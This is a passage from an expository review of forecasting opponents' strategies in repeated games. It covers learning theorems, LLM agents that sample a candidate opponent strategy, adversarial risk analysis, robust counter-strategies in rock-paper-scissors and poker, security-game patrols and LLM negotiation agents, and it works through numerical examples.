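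Passing the test doesn't guarantee that players will learn, but Norman gives examples in which they can. In one, the players get equilibrium outcomes exactly when they choose the same action. Both know that the other's strategy depends on no more than a certain number of past rounds, and both start by treating all such strategies as equally likely. If the limit is long enough, the set contains nearly optimal strategies whose play both can learn to predict, and the players end up close to equilibrium. They have to know the limit because otherwise, however long they have played, the other's strategy might still depend on rounds further back than they have considered.

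Norman shows that there are beliefs and strategies that work together, but not that real players have them. He does narrow down the games in which learning to predict other players is a problem, and those that remain are much the same as Foster and Young's.

### AI agents that sample a hypothesis

Kang extends this work to AI agents that sample one candidate strategy from their posterior and plan for it alone. Such an agent will sometimes plan for the wrong opponent, but Kang shows that the loss from sampling is limited by the chance that two independent draws from the posterior would differ,

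D = 1 − Σ P(s | h)²,

with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. As the posterior settles on one strategy, *D* shrinks to zero. It doesn't matter if several candidates remain, provided that they all give the agent the same payoff from every plan it could follow.

Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof assumes that each agent has a finite list of candidate strategies that includes the other's true strategy, that observed play eventually rules out every other candidate that would make a difference, and that each agent carries out the plan it has chosen. Kang also excludes games that fail Norman's test.

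The assumption about the list is the hardest to accept. When both agents sample and plan, each agent's true strategy is the whole procedure of sampling and planning. A list of simple rules like grim trigger doesn't include that procedure, although the agent may come to behave exactly like one of the rules. The theorem therefore assumes a good part of what Nachbar showed to be difficult.

Kang tried the idea on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five repeated games: a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game like the choice of standards, and games about price promotions, helping someone who may stop working, and selling goods of hidden quality. In each of 20 runs per game, two copies of the model played each other for at least 200 rounds. The first version of the model chose its action directly. The second predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. The third named a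 likely strategy for the opponent, and a separate calculation then simulated several plans against that strategy and picked the best. The scores show how often the two copies' moves fitted the stated pattern in rounds 190 to 200.

| Pattern of play | Direct choice | Predict the next move | Sample a strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
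| A particular cooperative equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 99.5% to 100% |
| The same, with payoffs hidden | 0% to 10% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 79% |

The top row is an easy test. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes. The other rows are evidence for sampling and planning. The prompt described the cooperative strategies and told all three versions of the model to expect their opponent to follow them. Only one version used this information successfully, so planning ahead clearly helped. But because the model was given this information, the experiment doesn't show that it could have worked out the opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. The experiment also doesn't test the hardest cases, because none of the five games rewards surprise in the way that matching pennies does.

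### What follows for a few observations

All of these theorems concern what happens eventually. Kalai and Lehrer's condition also limits how often a forecaster can be badly surprised, but not when. Suppose Ben's strategy doesn't randomise and Anna's prior gives it a probability of one in a million. The product of the probabilities she gives to each move he makes can never fall below one in a million, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. Every move to which she gave less than a 50% chance at least halves the product, so there can be at most 19 such moves, since 20 halvings would take it below one in a million.

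Nineteen mistakes are a negligible share of an infinite game, but they could all come in the first 19 rounds, so a forecaster who has only ten rounds might be wrong in every one. They could also come after a thousand rounds without a mistake, if Ben is waiting for something that hasn't happened yet. A tiny grain of truth is therefore of little use to a forecaster with few observations, who needs a prior that gives the right strategy a substantial probability.

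Kang's limit on the loss from sampling is also weak after a few moves. In the four-round prisoner's dilemma with three candidate strategies, *D* is 0.18. Adding grim trigger to the list raises *D* to 0.55, so the limit is more than half of the full range of payoffs, though the actual loss may be far smaller.

The impossibility results are no more informative about short games. Foster and Young show that at least one player's forecasts never become accurate, but inaccurate forecasts can still be useful. In the fictitious play example, Ben used his counts to predict Anna's move correctly in 12 of 20 rounds, which is better than guessing. Foster and Young's theorem also requires both players to be perfectly rational, and a person with habits may not notice that a forecaster has spotted them. How the forecaster should protect herself in case that person does notice is a separate question.

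Over a few rounds, the payoffs may be a better guide than the theorems to whether a pattern will last. If Ben has played heads three times in a row and loses whenever Anna guesses correctly, she should expect him to try to break the pattern. But a manufacturer that has picked standard A three times in a row wants the other firm to expect A again, and has good reason to keep picking it.

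## How should one act on an uncertain forecast?

Kadane and Larkey advised treating a forecast of another player's moves like a weather forecast and picking the action with the highest expected payoff. But unlike the weather, an opponent may notice that we are acting on a forecast and do something else.

### Advice for one side

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, based a method of advising negotiators on this idea in his 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, and called it "asymmetrically prescriptive/descriptive". His later memoir, *Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002), gives the example of a negotiator who must decide whether to keep talking or break off and act alone. She needs a prescription for her own choice and a description of the others' choices. *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality* (Zeckhauser, 2017) explains the idea using decision trees,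 where other people's decisions take the place of chance events.

Suppose the negotiator can get £40,000 by leaving now. If she stays, she gets £70,000 if the other side accepts her terms and £20,000 if they refuse. An adviser would tell her to stay if they assumed that the other side will accept any deal better than no deal. But if people in that position actually accept such terms only 30% of the time, staying is worth 0.3 × 70,000 + 0.7 × 20,000 = £35,000 on average, so she should leave.

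Negotiation research can help predict what people will do. *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation* (Tsay and Bazerman, 2009) describes a study in which people preferred a deal giving $7 to each side over one giving them $8 and the other side $10. A negotiator who offers the second deal, expecting gratitude for the extra dollar, may be refused. The same research also gives reason to doubt that the client is rational. In one negotiation class, 68% of the MBA students predicted that their results would be in the top quarter. An adviser therefore can't simply accept the client's own forecast and choose the best response to it.

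*Negotiation Analysis*, a review of the field that grew out of Raiffa's work, adds that advisers in this tradition don't usually assume that everybody knows all the elements of the game. They ask how each tactic would change the probabilities of the possible outcomes instead of looking for a unique equilibrium.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Kadane and Larkey gave no procedure for finding the probabilities that their method needs. Adversarial risk analysis is an attempt to supply one. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) traces it to a 2009 paper by David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks, and stresses that it solves the problem for one player only. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it, a defender facing an attacker would do the following:

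1. She lists her own options and decides how much she values each possible outcome.
2. She sets out the attacker's problem from his side, including his options, his goals, his beliefs and the way he makes decisions. Wherever she is unsure, she uses a probability distribution.
3. She draws one possible attacker from those distributions, works out what he would do, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose action *a* is her forecast, π(*a*).
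4. She picks the action *d* that maximises Σ u(d, a) π(a), where *u* is her own payoff.

Banks and colleagues illustrate the method with an auction for a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Daphne and Apollo submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. Daphne may be unsure of the book's condition, its value to Apollo, and how he decides what to bid.

Suppose Daphne believes that Apollo sees her as a naive bidder and that he thinks his chance of winning is proportional to the ninth power of his bid. If the book is worth *v* to him, he chooses his bid *a* to maximise (*v* − *a*)*a*⁹, so he bids 90% of *v*. She doesn't know *v*, but thinks it lies between $140 and $200 and is most likely about $170. If she uses a triangular distribution for *v*, her forecast of his bid runs from $126 to $180, with a peak at $153. The book is worth $175 to her.

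| Daphne's bid | Chance of winning | Profit if she wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 40% | $25 | $9.88 |
| $156 | 60% | $19 | $11.49 |
| $162 | 78% | $13 | $10.11 |

Her best bid is about $156. (Banks and colleagues give $161.67 for these figures, but that appears to be a slip, since it would earn her about $1.24 less on average.)

She can also use the method when she is unsure how Apollo thinks. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to the model above and a 50% chance to his simply bidding what the book is worth to him. Her best bid rises only to about $158, but her expected profit falls to about $7.20. This large change in the forecast makes little difference to how much she should bid, but it matters a lot if she is deciding whether to attend the auction.

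### How far to follow the opponent's reasoning

The second step is harder than it looks because Apollo's bid depends on what he expects Daphne to bid, so to forecast his bid she has to forecast his forecast. His forecast may in turn depend on what he thinks she expects him to bid. Each further level of reasoning requires three more inputs that Daphne doesn't know for certain: a player's payoffs, that player's beliefs about how actions lead to outcomes, and that player's forecast of the other.

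The decision-maker has to stop at some level of reasoning. Banks and colleagues note that people rarely reason beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess, which is one reason to stop early. But they find it more natural for her to continue until she has no more information, then use a distribution that treats the remaining possibilities evenly.

In rock-paper-scissors neither rule helps much. If we expect rock, we should play paper. An opponent who foresees this plays scissors, so we should play rock, so he should play paper, so we should play scissors, which brings him back to rock. However many steps ahead we reason, he can beat us by reasoning one step further. If we treat his expectations about us as completely unknown, all three of his moves become equally likely and we have no reason to prefer any of ours.

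The regress doesn't arise when the defender moves first and the attacker sees her choice. He doesn't need to forecast it, so she only has to model his goals and his beliefs about the outcomes. Banks and colleagues show that in this case the method leads the defender to the same choice as Harsanyi's equilibrium for players who are uncertain about each other, if her probabilities match those that Harsanyi's theory assumes are common knowledge.

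### Eight moves of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In the eight rounds we have seen, an opponent played rock four times, paper twice and scissors twice. Should we start playing paper?

The evidence that he favours rock is weak. Someone choosing uniformly at random would play rock at least four times in eight about 26% of the time. We would have found four papers or four scissors just as striking, and a random player plays some move at least four times about 74% of the time.

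This weakness is only a slight reason to avoid paper. If he chooses uniformly, paper earns 0 on average, as does every other move, so acting on a false pattern does no harm. If he plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. But if he anticipates us and plays scissors, paper loses 1 every time.

The alternative is the safe mixture, each move a third of the time, which averages 0 whatever he does. Suppose the 50-25-25 forecast is right with probability *c*, and otherwise he plays scissors. Always playing paper then earns

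0.25c − (1 − c),

which is above 0 only if *c* is greater than 0.8. If we also allow for his being a uniform player, the same condition becomes a ratio: the rock habit must be more than four times as likely as the counter-move.

The 50% figure is an estimate, and probably too high. Banks and colleagues describe a standard correction, which adds a constant to each count before converting the counts to probabilities. If we add 1, the estimate for rock is 5/11 and paper's expected gain is 0.18, so *c* has to be above 85%. If most people we have met play nearly uniformly, we might add 10 instead. The gain then shrinks to 0.05, and *c* has to be above 95%.

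### Hedging against a counter-move

If we are worried about scissors, we could play rock, which breaks even against the 50-25-25 mix and beats scissors. But an opponent clever enough to foresee paper might foresee rock too. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) address this with a modified game, in which the opponent follows the forecast with probability *c* and otherwise plays a best response to our strategy. Our equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

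For the rock-paper-scissors forecast, it is one of the three strategies below. The last three columns give the average payoff when the opponent follows the forecast with probability *c* and otherwise responds in the way that hurts us most.

| Strategy | Forecast right | Worst case | c = 0.7 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
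| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

The safe mixture is best when *c* is below 2/3. Between 2/3 and 8/9, we should hedge by playing paper two thirds of the time and rock the rest. We should always play paper only when *c* is above 8/9. At 0.8, always playing paper does only as well as the safe mixture, and the hedged strategy beats both.

The strategy in the table does well because it never plays scissors, our worst move against somebody who favours rock, and sometimes plays rock to protect against scissors. A cruder compromise, playing the safe mixture two thirds of the time and paper otherwise, has the same worst case but earns only half as much when the forecast is right. No strategy with a worst case of −0.33 does better against the forecast than the one in the table.

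Johanson and colleagues tested such responses in two-player Texas hold'em poker. The responses were far more robust than ordinary best responses and still exploited the tendencies in the forecast. But the method needs a full model of the opponent, and it relies on that model equally in every situation. Poker has an enormous number of situations, and a record of someone's play may include some of them hundreds of times and others never.

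Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that restricted Nash responses can do badly when the model comes from limited data. Their alternative, the data-biased response, sets *c* separately for each situation and raises it with the number of times the opponent has been seen there. It performed better with few observations.

A more detailed model of an opponent may be closer to the truth, but we have fewer observations for each part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that our confidence, *c*, starts at zero and rises by 9 percentage points per observation, up to 90%. After eight moves in one situation, *c* is 72% and we use the hedged strategy. Now suppose we suspect that the opponent plays differently after a win, a loss and a draw. We can use only seven of the eight moves, because the first has no previous result. If they split 3, 2 and 2, then *c* is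 at most 27% in any situation, and we should play safe in all of them.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A more cautious player might refuse any expected loss. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) study repeated two-player zero-sum games and call a strategy safe if, whatever the opponent does, its expected payoff over the whole match is at least what equilibrium play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, that means an expected payoff of at least 0.

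Gambling with winnings that came from luck isn't safe. Suppose we play the safe mixture in round 1 and, if we win, play paper in round 2. An opponent who knows our plan then plays scissors and wins round 2. We win round 1 a third of the time, so our expected total is 0 from round 1 and −1/3 from round 2. After a first-round win we can't end up behind, since the worst result is one win and one loss, but that win was already balanced by an equally likely loss in round 1.

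We can gamble with a gift, which is a choice by the opponent that does worse than necessary against our equilibrium strategy. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors may also forfeit a round, which gives us a point whatever we played. If he forfeits once, we can play paper in the next round and still be sure of an expected total of at least 0. Ganzfried and Sandholm prove that a player can safely depart from equilibrium strategies to exploit her opponent only in games where such gifts exist. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has none, because every move earns 0 against the safe mixture. A player who insists on safety must therefore ignore the opponent's rocks, whether she has seen four or four hundred.

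Other games do allow gifts, such as when a poker player folds an unbeatable hand. In experiments with Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game, Ganzfried and Sandholm found that risking the winnings from gifts earned significantly more than only choosing among equilibrium strategies. Their safe methods also did better than an ordinary best response to the opponent model when the opponent was strong and changed its play. The safety guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games with known payoffs, so it doesn't carry over directly to bargaining, where the safest result may be no deal.

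Smooth fictitious play, a version of fictitious play that adds a small random amount to each action's estimated payoff, offers a looser guarantee. With the right amount of noise, the player's expected total shortfall against the best single strategy in hindsight grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, a known result restated in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Her average shortfall can therefore be half as large over 100 rounds as over 25, even if the opponent keeps changing, but the guarantee gives her little protection over eight rounds.

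### Patrols against real people

Security games give defenders a practical reason to model how attackers actually behave. In *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, Liu and Halpern (2023) had people recruited online play a poacher for 100 rounds. In each round, the poacher and a computerised ranger chose a site. The poacher lost 1 if they chose the same site, and otherwise gained the probability that the poacher's site held a rhino. The ranger's payoff was the reverse. Most people visited sites roughly in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino, a habit called probability matching.

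Suppose a ranger patrols three sites, and the chance of a rhino is 80% at site 1 and 40% at each of sites 2 and 3. In equilibrium, the ranger guards site 1 44% of the time and each of the others 28%. The poacher goes to site 1 only 28% of the time, because the ranger is there so often. A probability matcher goes there 50% of the time and to each of the others 25%.

| Patrol | Ranger's payoff against a probability matcher | Worst case |
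|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, 44-28-28 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Always guard site 1 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

The behavioural forecast changes the recommendation from spreading the patrols to guarding only site 1. The worst case is that the poacher realises this and goes elsewhere. Guarding site 1 is better than the equilibrium patrol if the forecast has more than about a 56% chance of being right, a much lower threshold than the 80% in rock-paper-scissors.

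However, Liu and Halpern also observed people avoiding sites where the ranger had caught them. A ranger who always guards site 1 will catch a probability matcher there every other round, so the matcher will soon learn to stay away. The forecast is therefore most likely to fail when the ranger acts on it by always guarding site 1.

In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) tested several ways of calculating how often three guards should protect each of eight gates. People played the attackers and chose which gate to attack. A method that assumed logit responses protected the gates better than the leading earlier method designed for human attackers.

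Such a model changes the defence. Against a perfectly rational attacker, a defender can protect a valuable gate just enough to make another one slightly more attractive, and the attacker will never choose the valuable gate. An attacker who makes logit responses will choose it fairly often, since the two gates are almost equally attractive to him. If a successful attack there would be a disaster, the defender should move more guards to it. The game was played for small stakes by people who weren't criminals, but it tests the defence as well as the forecast. The patrol plans discussed earlier, from which Haghtalab and colleagues estimate attackers' preferences, could supply the parameters for such a model.

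### When opponent models raised payoffs

Three works from the past year test when a forecast of an opponent is worth having. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained programs to compete for food on a small grid, where each could see only nearby squares. Some programs had a model that predicted where the opponent was heading. The sparser of two maps had seven pieces of food, so evenly matched players would average 3.5 each.

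| Opponent | Extra food when seeing 2 squares away | Extra food when seeing 5 squares away |
|---|---|---|
| The food-seeker used in training | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| A different food-seeker | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| An opponent that tracks the learner | 0.12 | 0.02 |

These figures are for the settings in which the programs without the model also trained successfully. The figure in the last row is close to zero relative to the variation between training runs. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the learner doesn't know where a food-seeker is heading, whereas a tracker is heading for the learner itself. On a second map, where food was packed closely together, the model hardly helped in settings where ordinary training worked, because a player who lost one piece of food could quickly reach another.

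Switching off the predictions after training eliminated the program's advantage in five of the six comparisons with food-seekers and trackers on the sparse map. In one, the program went from 0.64 ahead to 0.47 behind. This test exaggerates the value of the predictions, because the program had never trained with a blank map. In harder settings the model also made training more stable, and much of that benefit remained with the predictions switched off. Each setting had only three training runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers.

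Liu and colleagues tested language models in two repeated negotiation games, one over a sale and one over an exchange of resources. Their agent generates five possible next moves and simulates the rest of the negotiation after each one, using a second language model that imitates the opponent based on past rounds. It then makes the move with the best simulated result. They tested the agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, all now old models, in two roles in each game. On average, it earned more than the plain language model in all 12 cases, and more than every alternative method in the main comparison in 11.

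Part of the gain came from considering several moves. When a language model rated the five candidates without simulating the opponent, Qwen3's results as a seller improved almost as much as with the full method. But as a buyer, Qwen3 gained about two and a half times as much with the simulated opponent as without it.

Sometimes the more important question is whether there is an opponent at all. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a convoy commander choosing a route through a 6-by-6 grid of streets. In some runs, an insurgent could cut the value of a neighbouring stop by 30%. The commander scored about 70 points without an insurgent and between 30 and 40 with one. Allowing for an insurgent raised her score by about 5 points when he was present and lowered it by nearly 5 when he wasn't. She should therefore allow for him if she thinks there is at least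 a roughly even chance that he is present. This was an easy test of opponent modelling, because the insurgent always followed one of the two rules that the commander considered possible.

### Why the most accurate forecast may not be the best one to act on

An accurate forecast limits how badly we can choose. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the forecast puts a share ε of its probability on the wrong moves. Our estimate of each action's payoff is then wrong by at most ε, so the action we pick can be at most 2ε worse than the best one. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for negotiations with several turns, where the errors from each of the opponent's turns add up.

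This is only an upper limit, and a less accurate forecast can still lead to a better decision. Suppose there is a 60% chance that our rock-paper-scissors opponent will keep favouring rock, and a 40% chance that he will counter whatever we do. One forecaster puts the first chance at 90%, and another puts it at 10%. The 90% forecast is more accurate, but a player who believes it will always play paper and lose 0.25 per round on average. A player who believes the 10% forecast will play the safe mixture, which is the best choice when the true chance is 60%. In this game, we can lose up to 1 per round by trusting a pattern too much, but miss out on at most 0.25 by trusting it too little.

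Standard accuracy scores don't account for these costs, and they reward improvements that make no difference to the decision. In the convoy simulation, the results hardly changed if the commander's estimates of costs and payoffs were 10% too high or too low when an insurgent was present. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments, a model won more while predicting less well, which is another reason to measure predictive accuracy and decision quality separately.

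With few observations, it may be worth training a model to improve the decision it will inform. In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker model to maximise the defender's expected utility, instead of training it for accuracy and then optimising the defence. This produced better defences when data were limited. A model trained this way can be accurate about the targets where mistakes would harm the defender most, even if it is wrong about others.

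A player may want a deliberately wrong forecast. Optimistic priors raised payoffs in Albrecht and colleagues' experiments, and Liu and colleagues similarly instruct their simulated opponent to respond favourably whenever the real opponent's response is uncertain. This makes the agent more likely to try offers it has never made, and so to find out whether the real opponent would accept them.
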